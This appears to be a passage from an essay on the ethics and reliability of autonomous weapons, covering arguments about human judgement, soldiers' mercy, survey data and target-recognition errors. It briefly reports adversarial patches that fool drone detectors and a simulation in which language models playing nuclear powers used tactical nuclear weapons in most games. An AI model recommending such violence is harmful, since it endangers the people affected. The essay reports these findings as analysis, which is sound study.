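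Armies do not insist that soldiers engage in the moral reflection that machines lack. Defense One (2015) pointed out that nobody demands that soldiers consider the gravity of their actions every time they pull a trigger. Leveringhaus gives the example of NATO's bomber crews in the Kosovo war, who flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at given coordinates and never saw the people below. He finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was their main concern.

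He traces the disagreement to two traditions in the ethics of killing. In the agent-centred tradition, whether a killing is permissible depends on the intentions of the person who kills. In the target-centred tradition, it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, for instance by being responsible for an unjust threat. Someone in the target-centred tradition has no reason to care that a machine feels nothing when it attacks a liable target.

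Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, have since tried to connect the killer's capacities with the victim's rights. On their account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in relation to opponents who can reason morally and grasp the value of life. This would explain why an unthinking bomber pilot differs from a machine, since the pilot is capable of understanding what he is doing. It would also give a machine's victim grounds for complaint, because the attack breaks the terms on which soldiers face one another.

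However, no soldier has signed such terms, and conscripts may not have agreed to fight at all. Soldiers might equally want opponents who make the fewest mistakes about who has surrendered. The argument also requires us to treat the weapon, rather than the commander who launched it, as the soldier's opponent, the same assumption that created a problem for Sparrow's argument.

### Being able not to fire

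Leveringhaus argues that taking humans away from the point of attack makes it impossible to revise the decision to kill. Soldiers have often declined to engage the enemy, even under orders, but an autonomous weapon that has selected a person will carry out its programming. He calls this the Argument from Human Agency, and it does not depend on claims about dignity or about what goes on inside a machine.

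Leveringhaus argues that killing is seldom desirable, even when it is permissible. Many soldiers are liable to attack only because they are soldiers, and have done nothing in particular to deserve it. For example, a munition might find an enemy soldier washing in a river. He is a lawful target and has no right to be spared, but a human who saw him might let him live out of pity, and most people would think better of that human for it.

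One objection is that modern weapons have already made it difficult to change one's mind. Leveringhaus accepts this, and thinks it shows that many existing weapons are more troubling than people suppose. But even a pilot at high altitude has to decide whether to release the bomb. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh rejects the related view that the moment before impact is the last chance to reconsider, so that leaving that moment to a machine abdicates moral and legal responsibility. He argues that humans are biased, whereas engineers could make machines that enforce the law without bias. A soldier who is free to show mercy is also free to be cruel, but an army can forbid cruelty and still allow mercy, whereas a weapon that nobody can recall leaves no room for either.

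Leveringhaus's argument is modest. The soldier in the river has no right to be spared, so other goods can outweigh sparing him, and Leveringhaus accepts that autonomous weapons might be justified if they saved enough lives. Most philosophers who appeal to dignity would reject that trade-off. But his argument needs no controversial premise about machine minds, and it identifies a real loss when no human makes the decision to kill. He wants defenders of the weapons to prove that they would save enough lives to make up for that loss.

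### What a supervisor's approval would satisfy

Suppose a supervisor must now approve the strike on the launcher beside the bakery. His approval answers the codifiability argument only if he does the weighing himself. The machine can count the people in the bakery, but he must also know what the launcher is about to do, what other means are available and whether the strike can wait. If he sees only a recommendation to fire, the machine's estimate has in effect replaced his judgement.

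Approval also brings in someone who can act for reasons, so it answers the specific objection raised by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. The supervisor's reasons may still be bad, since one who hates the people in the town could approve the same strikes as one who regrets each of them. A supervisor can rely on a machine for some of the facts and still act for good reasons, as soldiers do when they rely on scouts and intelligence officers, but he must decide for himself whether those facts justify killing.

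A supervisor satisfies the stronger, Nagelian version of the argument from respect if he considers the people he is about to kill and why they are legitimate targets. Asaro thinks a human decision is necessary but not sufficient, and that the person making it needs training, information and time to deliberate. He says someone who confirms a stream of targets under pressure may be no better than an automaton. It is harder to design a system that satisfies Sparrow's appeal to convention, because that depends on whether people regard the supervisor's approval as respectful.

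Leveringhaus requires less. In his account, the supervisor needs a real opportunity to refuse, close enough to the attack to respond to what is happening. A supervisor watching a weapon that fires unless he stops it could have that opportunity. But to be able to show mercy, he has to see the man in the river, and a marker on a map would not be enough.

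## How human soldiers and machines judge in practice

Leveringhaus assumes that a human who saw the soldier washing in the river might let him live. Soldiers have sometimes shown such mercy, but they have also tortured prisoners and massacred villagers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, partly because they can be built without fear or anger.

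### Soldiers who would not shoot

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts by soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to fire. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. George Orwell held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but a man with falling trousers seemed to him a fellow creature. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu was aiming at an Austrian officer when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too, and could no longer shoot. He asked his corporal whether he would fire, and the corporal also refused.

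All three targets were lawful, and Walzer does not claim otherwise. The bath, the trousers and the cigarette had no military significance, but each made the enemy look like a person rather than a target. An engineer writing rules for a weapon would probably not think of any of them. This restraint can be fragile, since the German in Graves's story died anyway.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, tells a more recent story in *Army of None* (2018). He was with a small team on a mountainside in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around them with some goats. The soldiers heard chirping and later realised that she had been carrying a radio and reporting their position. Fighters arrived soon after she left. Scharre says that nobody on the team suggested shooting her, although scouting for the enemy made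 her a lawful target and the law sets no minimum age. A machine that attacked every lawful target would have killed her.

Engineers could program a weapon not to attack children, if it could recognise them. That rule would cover this girl's case, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, whereas Scharre's team did not need a rule.

These stories prove that soldiers sometimes spare people they may lawfully kill, and show what can move them to do so, but they cannot show how often this happens. A soldier who shoots a man in his bath has less reason to write about it than one who lets him live, and a soldier who kills a child may have strong reasons to keep quiet.

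### Marshall's claims about who fired

The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. His claim, based on interviews with infantrymen after battles, seemed to show that reluctance to kill was common. Arkin cites a version in which 15% of 400 men fired during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity.

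These numbers are unreliable. The historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculations needed to produce them. Spiller also reported that an officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired.

Noel Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, acknowledges the criticism of Marshall's methods but thinks other evidence supports the general finding that many soldiers are unwilling to kill. He cites low hit rates that the military historian Richard Holmes collected from past battles. At Wissembourg in 1870, for example, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans advancing across open fields and hit 404 of them. Sharkey also cites Dave Grossman, a retired American officer, who notes that 90% of the 27,574 muskets recovered after the battle of Gettysburg were still loaded, one of them with 23 charges.

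Reluctance to kill is one explanation, but there are others. Frightened men shoot badly, and smoke and distance make their aim worse. A soldier hit just after reloading drops a loaded musket, and one who rams in charge after charge without firing may be panicking. Holmes has better evidence, though it is also an anecdote, in the story of a British lieutenant in the First World War who walked along his trench hitting his men with the flat of his sword to make them stop firing into the air.

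Even if Marshall had been right, a general reluctance to fire would not be moral judgement. A rifleman who never shoots spares the man in the bath but also fails to stop the man about to throw a grenade into a cellar full of civilians. The moral argument depends on soldiers being able to tell these cases apart.

Sharkey concludes instead that distance makes killing easier, because it reduces both the fear of dying and the resistance to killing. Arkin agrees that distance can dull a soldier's awareness that the targets are people. This is a problem for anyone who expects a supervisor to supply the humanity that a machine lacks. Graves and Orwell each saw a man, through a sight or across a trench, but the supervisor of an autonomous weapon may be very far from its targets.

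### Arkin's case for robots

Arkin first argues that robots could do better than human soldiers because robots do not need to protect themselves. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast may fire because waiting could kill him. A robot could hold its fire until the threat was certain, since its commander could accept losing it.

His second reason concerns emotions. He lists revenge for fallen comrades, frustration, and pleasure in the power of killing among the causes of war crimes. He also mentions "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort or ignore information that contradicts what they already believe. He thinks it contributed to the *Vincennes* shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988. In his view, robots need not have any of these weaknesses.

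Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information from more sources than a soldier can. A robot working alongside soldiers could record and report their misconduct, and its presence alone might deter them.

Some of these benefits do not require autonomy. An operator who controls an armed robot from a distant base is in no danger, so he too can wait until he is sure, and the robot can record what his unit does. He can also look at better sensor images before deciding. Autonomy adds speed and removes the operator's emotions from the decision.

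Sharkey answers that a robot incapable of rage or vengefulness would also be incapable of sympathy and remorse. The soldiers in Walzer's stories held back because of what they felt, so a machine without feelings would lack their reason for mercy as well as the motives for atrocity. Arkin could reply that removing emotions is still worthwhile if anger leads soldiers to kill more civilians than sympathy leads them to spare, but nobody has measured either.

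Another difficulty is that some of the causes on Arkin's list come from commanders and governments as much as from frightened soldiers. These include pressure to produce a high body count, unclear orders, and killing civilians because it helps to win the war. The people who set a weapon's targets may think in this way even if, as Arkin says, such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. The weapon will carry out their orders unless its designers have built in limits that a commander cannot remove.

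Arkin is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He wrote in 2010 that it was "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed. He listed several unsolved problems, including turning the law of war into rules that a machine can apply in real time, telling combatants from civilians, and making clear who is responsible for the weapon. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he said the goal was attainable, "but not soon and not easily". He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

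His benchmark is whether a robot obeys the law of war better than human soldiers do in similar circumstances. The robot does not have to be perfect or have all of a person's moral faculties. Applying the benchmark requires knowing how soldiers behave.

### The Army's survey in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV). The team worked in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). Its survey was the first in the series to ask about ethics. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Jelinek's Associated Press report, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (2007).

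The answers below come from Arkin's summary and Jelinek's report.

| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a unit member for unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
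| Torture should be allowed to gather important information | 36% | 39% |

About 10% of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone "when it was not necessary". The acting Army surgeon general said troops with high levels of anger or combat exposure, or signs of a mental health problem, were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Arkin treats this as support for his view that anger causes misconduct, although heavy combat could cause both the anger and the misconduct.

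The published figures do not fully agree. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives lower numbers for soldiers in the same survey, with 44% willing to report a killing and 31% damage to property. It also reports that 13% of soldiers admitted damaging property unnecessarily, which is more than the 10% reported for all mistreatment.

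The answers are also easy to misread. According to Warner and colleagues, soldiers answered the reporting questions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a midpoint. The soldiers who did not agree that they would report a killing therefore include those who chose the midpoint, so not all of them said they would keep silent. The questions about mistreatment left soldiers to judge what was "necessary", which Warner and colleagues say was deliberately subjective to encourage honest answers. According to Jelinek, officials had chosen the units with the most combat, so the results do not describe the average American soldier or soldiers in general.

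The survey's most serious limitation for Arkin's purpose is that it measured attitudes and lesser forms of abuse, and none of the published questions about the soldiers' own conduct covered unlawful killings of civilians. The survey is good evidence that many troops in heavy combat held attitudes that endanger civilians, but it does not provide an error rate that an autonomous weapon would have to beat.

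### Whether soldiers can improve

Sharkey suggested spending the money for robot ethics on training and monitoring soldiers instead. Warner and colleagues found some evidence that training works. In a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq, officers led their subordinates in discussions of 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it, then compared the results.

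The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who had hit or kicked a noncombatant fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share willing to report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

The whole brigade received the training, so there was no untrained comparison group, and the soldiers may partly have learned which answers their officers wanted. But misconduct usually increases with combat exposure, and the second group had seen more combat in several respects. In the same study, combat exposure predicted mistreatment even after the researchers allowed for mental health, rank and other factors, while post-traumatic stress disorder did not.

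If an afternoon of discussion can change soldiers' conduct this much, the human benchmark is not fixed. A weapon that outperforms badly led troops may do worse than well-led ones, so anyone who claims that it is better than soldiers needs to specify which soldiers they are comparing it with.

### AI models and written moral cases

Arkin planned to program the law of war into robots as explicit constraints. Researchers have since tested large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, on moral questions. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o give advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's.

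Models also do well at expressing empathy. Across four experiments by Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025), 556 participants read replies to people describing personal experiences. The participants rated an AI model's replies as more compassionate than those from humans, including trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from the AI.

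Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to a sample of Americans. The models preferred inaction more than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the choice they recommended. If a weapon's software had this bias, it might hold fire when asked "Should I fire?" and attack the same person when asked "Should I hold fire?"

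Unlawful orders have received less attention. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested whether eight language models would refuse requests that openly violated international humanitarian law. Most refused, though their explanations varied in clarity. An order that names a hospital as the target is easy to recognise as unlawful, but soldiers more often receive coordinates and a claim that enemy fighters are there.

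In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. This shows that a model able to give thoughtful moral advice in one setting may recommend extreme violence in another. It does not predict what a weapon would do, because the models were playing a role and nobody could be hurt.

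In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make a mathematical argument that would apply to better models too. They imagine an engineer, suspected of sabotage, who delivers software to control a railway switch. A robot can read all the code. It should detain her if any possible input would make the software send a train towards people working on the track, and release her otherwise. There is always a right answer, and the robot has all the relevant information.

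No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether a harmful instruction can ever run. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that did the opposite of whatever the first predicted for it. The second program would run forever if the first predicted that it would stop, and stop if the first predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

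This rules out a machine that always makes the right moral choice, but Arkin never promised one. A robot could still judge most real programs correctly, and Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human could do better.

### From a written case to a battlefield

A model that agrees with human verdicts does not necessarily feel empathy. The participants who preferred the AI's replies were judging its words, and a model can learn which words people find compassionate without caring about anyone. The words may be enough for someone being comforted online, but they are not enough for people who think that whoever kills must act for the right reasons. A lack of empathy could also affect behaviour. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but his sympathy for an enemy soldier stopped him from firing. A model's compassionate language would protect such a soldier only if it reliably affected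 whether the weapon fired.

Judging a written case is also easier than judging a scene, because the writer has already identified what is happening and which details matter, as in "A man runs along a trench, holding up his trousers." A weapon's camera supplies only pixels, so the software must work out that there is a man, that he is holding his trousers and not a grenade, and that this matters. Scharre's team misunderstood the chirping radio at first, even though they were watching the girl. A model given a written version of the story would have read that she was a scout.

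Testing a weapon's judgement would therefore mean testing the whole system, including its sensors, in conditions similar to those commanders expect to use it in. The software in such a weapon may also have little in common with a chatbot, so good advice from a language model is not evidence that a loitering munition built to recognise vehicles will judge well.

### Which human to compare with the machine

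Arkin's comparison of machines with actual soldiers is the right one for a commander who must send either a platoon or a machine, because she has no ideal soldiers to send to protect the civilians in the area. This holds only if she uses the record of troops like hers on similar missions.

But comparing legal violations leaves out some of what human judgement adds. The girl with the goats and the German in the bath were lawful targets, so a weapon that killed both would have a perfect record by Arkin's benchmark. To see what would be lost, we have to compare the weapon with a conscientious soldier, the higher standard that armies set for their own troops. When the survey results came out, General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, did not accept the average. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* quotes his letter telling troops that "adherence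 to our values distinguishes us from our enemy".

The most useful comparison for deciding whether to keep a supervisor is between a machine alone and the same machine with a human. Suppose, with invented figures, that a soldier and a machine would each approve 10% of wrongful attacks and 90% of lawful ones. If both had to approve, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% of wrongful attacks would go ahead, but so would only 81% of lawful ones. The soldier could spare the man in the bath, and the machine could block a shot fired in anger. If the soldier simply accepted the machine's recommendation, however, 10% of wrongful attacks would go ahead, the same as with the machine alone.

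## How target recognition makes mistakes

The last calculation used a single error rate for the machine, but a weapon that finds its targets by camera works through several steps, and each can fail in its own way. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington research institute, lists three steps in which software detects a possible target, classifies it and tracks it. Sensing comes before these steps and engagement comes after.

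### One attack, step by step

The munition that destroyed the school bus first had to search the right road. Some Ukrainian drones find their way without satellite navigation by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, 2026). An incorrect match could put a weapon over the wrong road before it starts looking for a target.

*Sensing* turns light or heat into an image. Fog, rain, snow and darkness can degrade the image, and from a great height a bus may be only a few dozen pixels long. If the image does not show the children at the windows, software cannot recover that detail later.

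*Detection* means searching the image for anything that resembles the objects the software was trained to find, and drawing a box around it. The software may box a shadow or miss a vehicle under trees. Missing a vehicle usually means only that the army loses a target, but missing a person can be fatal, because the weapon may fire on a truck when the software hasn't detected the mechanic lying under it.

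*Classification* gives each box a label, such as "truck" or "armoured vehicle", with a score. If the designers included no label for buses and no way to answer "none of these", a bus will get the label of the listed object it most resembles. The designers also choose how high the score must be before the weapon attacks. Raising this threshold rejects more false targets, but also more real ones.

*Tracking* follows the boxed object from frame to frame while both it and the camera move. If a vehicle passes behind a building, the software may lose it and start following something else. According to CSIS, Ukrainian systems still have difficulty tracking camouflaged or fast-moving targets.

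*Engagement* is the final approach and the explosion. A correct identification can go out of date in these seconds if soldiers climb out of the targeted vehicle with their hands up or a child runs into the road. The munition may also land a few metres off target, which matters much more in a street than in a field.

An early mistake in target recognition can carry through to the later steps. If the system misclassifies a bus as a military target, tracking software that works perfectly will follow the bus as steadily as it would a tank, and the later steps may not reveal the error.

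### Conditions the software did not learn from

Recognition software learns from example images and works best on images like them. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and the conditions in which it is used. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists weather, street layout, types of vehicle, lighting, camera angle and image resolution among the causes for software that finds vehicles from the air.

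Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured how much worse a vehicle detector performs on infrared drone images from unfamiliar collections. They trained the detector on three collections of images and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The score depends on how many vehicles the detector finds, how accurately it places boxes around them and how few false alarms it raises, so it is not the percentage of vehicles correctly identified. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same three collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection that looked similar, and 25.6 on a fifth, which drones had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

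The fifth collection might be harder than the others, so a better comparison uses the same test images throughout. When the researchers added real infrared images from that collection to the training data, the score on its test images rose from 25.6 to 52.3. Unfamiliarity had therefore roughly halved the detector's score. Adding greyscale versions of the collection's ordinary colour photographs instead raised the score to 33.7. These photographs contain no information about heat, so part of the problem was the new viewpoint and scenery.

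Tests on military vehicles are rarer, because armies keep most of their images secret. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models that had learned only from civilian images. The test images came from a set of 3,316 frames that a European consortium had filmed in France and Norway. They show tanks, howitzers, cars and people, sometimes in snow or partly hidden by trees. The best model scored 29.3 out of 100 on a measure that accepts a detection if the box the model draws overlaps the object reasonably well. No model reached 10 on a stricter measure for small objects filmed from the air.

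We can't tell much from these scores about what a classified system trained on tanks can do. Some scores were also low for harmless reasons, such as a bounding box that left out a tank's barrel. But they are good evidence against putting an off-the-shelf civilian model in a weapon.

Using a larger model does not reliably solve this problem. Larger models did better in the military test, but *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines from drones and ground robots, found that they did not consistently keep more of their accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. The ranking of the detectors also changed, so an army that buys the detector that scored best on familiar images may not get the best one for its next war. A detector's score can fall almost to zero. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector's scores ranged from 0.608 out of 1 to 0.001 across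 four image collections, one of which showed tiny ships photographed from space.

Retraining helps only after someone has collected the new data. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors that identifies aircraft and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone, according to CSIS. Until then, the software has to classify a sound it wasn't trained on.

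### Deliberate deception

Enemies also try to fool target recognition deliberately. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS lists these decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, but elsewhere says AI software can spot decoys that fool the human eye. Both may be true at different times, since engineers keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its tricks.

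Some tricks that would not fool a person can also fool software. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a neural network labelled it an ostrich. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. Writers on autonomous weapons still often cite these examples, although the models involved are long out of date.

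Newer detectors have the same kind of weakness. Some combine an ordinary image with an infrared one, which ought to make them harder to fool. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that exploits their reliance on the two images matching. On a public set of drone images, it succeeded 78.4% of the time against an undefended detector. Three common defences reduced this to 74.5%, 73.3% and 52.1%. A patch designed to fool one detector also worked on two others, 91% and 59% of the time, so an enemy may not need a copy of the weapon's own software. These tests used recorded images, and a patch might work less often on a muddy vehicle in the rain.

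An enemy can also attack the information that reaches the weapon. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a tank crew about to fire at a military building when their data feed warns of civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the warning, but by coincidence civilians really are walking past. The crew hold their fire, and their belief is true and apparently well founded. Yet they would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. A weapon can also be right by luck, and a test that counts only correct outcomes would record this as a success.

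### The limits of visible features

Even when a classifier isn't deceived, it can learn only the distinctions in its labels. Liezenga and colleagues had to merge civilian and military vehicles into one class and all people into another, and they note that a human would still have to assess the threat. A perfect score on their test would not have shown whether a target was lawful.

Finer labels do not fully solve this. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit that CSIS describes, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. But both soldiers and families fleeing from them travel in minivans. Whether a minivan is a lawful target depends on its use, which the label does not identify.

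A system cannot reliably identify a fighter by his rifle, because a shepherd or a policeman may also carry one and an off-duty soldier may not. Devitt lists ways in which a fighter can hide his status, such as wearing no uniform, concealing his weapon or travelling with a child. She adds that receiving medical help from Médecins Sans Frontières does not show that someone is a civilian, because the organisation also treats wounded fighters.

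Surrender can be visible, as when a man raises his hands, but it is often ambiguous. A wounded soldier lying still looks much like one taking cover. A soldier may also have only a drone to surrender to. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw drones but no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield until he surrendered.

Current systems struggle to tell whether a target has already been destroyed. A Ukrainian pilot who flies the HX-2, an AI-equipped strike drone from the German company Helsing, told reporters that it could find targets by itself but could not do this (DW, *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). Recognising that a person intends to stop fighting is harder, because a thermal camera may show whether a vehicle's engine is still warm, but no camera measures intention.

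### When most people in view are civilians

Suppose that a classifier could nevertheless tell combatants from civilians, and that it was right 95% of the time about each group. A weapon surveys 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are combatants. The classifier flags 19 of the 20. It also flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it flags, about 72% are civilians:

P(civilian | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

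A weapon that attacked everyone its "95% accurate" classifier flagged would kill more than two civilians for each combatant. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and at these odds the status of anyone flagged is clearly in doubt.

The example assumes that the weapon examines everyone once, that each civilian is equally likely to trigger a false alarm, and that no other information bears on the decision. In practice, a farmer carrying a long tool is more likely to trigger one than a woman with a pram. A second look would help a great deal if its errors were independent of those in the first, because only about 12% of those flagged twice would be civilians. But the same camera viewing the same tool will probably produce the same error.

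The share of combatants among the people in view matters most. If half of the 1,000 were combatants, the same classifier would flag 475 of them and 25 civilians, so only 5% of those flagged would be civilians. To do as well in the town, it could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians. A commander can therefore protect civilians more by choosing the area carefully than an engineer can by improving the classifier by a few percentage points.

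### Hit rates in Ukraine

Most of the field evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone towards the target, selects the target on a screen and hands control to software, which steers the final several hundred metres even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software can lock on to vehicles or people, according to UNITED24 Media (2026). Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on small quadcopters and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

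CSIS reports that such guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. It bases these figures on agreement among interviewees from several military organisations and companies, and does not say how many missions they cover. The figures are also close to a 2024 forecast by a Ukrainian official, who told Reuters that AI-guided drones could reach about 80%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots. CSIS puts their success rate without the software at 30–50%, so the software would roughly double it.

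The numbers for the HX-2 are more precise but inconsistent. It hit its target in 5 of 14 missions in Ukraine, according to a POLITICO report that the research centre ECCI reposted as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). POLITICO had seen internal information from the German defence ministry. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt, gives the same count and traces it to a Ukrainian document. Both reports attribute the misses mainly to technical faults, including unstable video and limits in acquiring targets. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes them to Russian jamming.

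The HX-2 did far better in trials. Helsing claims hit rates close to 100% in Germany, Britain and Kenya. American soldiers scored 15 hits and two near misses in 17 engagements during an exercise in Lithuania, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026).

Helsing objects that 14 missions are too few to judge by, and they are too few to settle the true rate, which could plausibly lie anywhere from about 15 to 60%. But a drone that hit 90% of the time in combat would be extremely unlikely to hit only 5 times in 14. Either the drone has improved since those missions, or the front differs from the test range in ways that affect its hit rate. The crew that DW visited had to abort one mission when clouds disrupted the drone's navigation, but hit a truck on a later one in better weather. Their unit's senior sergeant said that an earlier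 and simpler Helsing drone, the HF-1, had also started badly and now hit more than half its targets.

These figures show how often drones reached their targets, not whether the targets were lawful. The guidance is also not very precise. CSIS explains that a guided drone is likely to hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point. In these figures, a drone that hits a van full of civilians because the pilot took them for soldiers counts as a hit, while one that misses a tank and explodes in an empty field counts as a failure. To work out how many strikes were lawful, investigators would need to know who or what each drone struck, what the pilot knew, and which civilians were nearby. No published figures cover this.

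The hit rates also provide little evidence of how well the software selects targets, which is its most disputed function. In most of these attacks a person selected the target and the software followed it, so the figures measure tracking and steering. Even when the HX-2 proposes a target, the pilot confirms it before the drone attacks.

### What developers say about reliability

Companies that build the technology disagree about how far to trust it, partly because their products differ. According to Kyiv Post, Helsing said it was confident that the HX-2's test results would carry over to the battlefield, even under jamming. It later told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

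The most prominent warning came from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems (the most capable general models) "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". According to Amodei, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. He said it had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if the company kept its restrictions, or to force it by law to remove them. Amodei refused to lift the bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* cites an Axios report that the department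 had already begun the process of applying the label.

Amodei does not reject such weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence, and said that his company had offered to help make them more reliable. His objection is mostly that the models make errors, which better models could resolve. His warning is more credible than a manufacturer's praise for its own drone, because he has inside knowledge of the models and risked losing business by speaking. But his statement contains no test results, and it concerns large general models, whereas the drones in Ukraine run small, specialised ones on cheap chips.

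### Tasks that machines already do better

Humans would not necessarily do better at every task. Missile defences such as Iron Dome already work too fast for people to contribute much. A drone pilot's video signal may arrive two or three seconds late, too late to hit a fast vehicle, while onboard software has no such delay. Devitt suggests that a weapon that detected a child walking into the target building might call off its attack faster than any human could, and that this advantage in timely knowledge counts in favour of using it.

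Missile defence also avoids many of the conditions that cause mistakes elsewhere. A rocket cannot surrender, and real targets may far outnumber harmless objects, the reverse of the town example. If 980 of 1,000 fast objects heading for a ship were missiles and 20 were harmless, a system that identified each kind correctly 95% of the time would fire at 931 missiles and one harmless object.

The same classifier would not keep that record in a busy air corridor, where nearly everything in the sky is an airliner. The proportions would be like those in the town, and most of the aircraft it identified as targets would be civilian.

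## Why a machine may not notice or recover from its mistakes

When software mislabels an airliner as a missile, or a school bus as an armoured vehicle, a person or machine may still *detect* the error and *stop* the attack before anyone dies. If that does not happen in time, all that remains is to *repair* the damage.

Most automated systems make mistakes that people can correct afterwards. A bank, for example, can reverse a mistaken payment. But nobody can undo a death, and compensation helps only the survivors. To save the first victim, someone or something must therefore detect the mistake early enough to stop the weapon before impact. Later detection can only prevent further deaths, and it may have to come from another source, because a loitering munition destroys its own camera when it explodes.

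*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how an American F-15E crew caught an error during an attack in the 1999 Kosovo war. The crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected a mobile radar, and the weapons officer steered it using the live picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. The officer had a live picture, control of the weapon and a harmless place to send it. A weapon without a supervisor would need its own way of detecting such an error.

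### How software could catch its own errors

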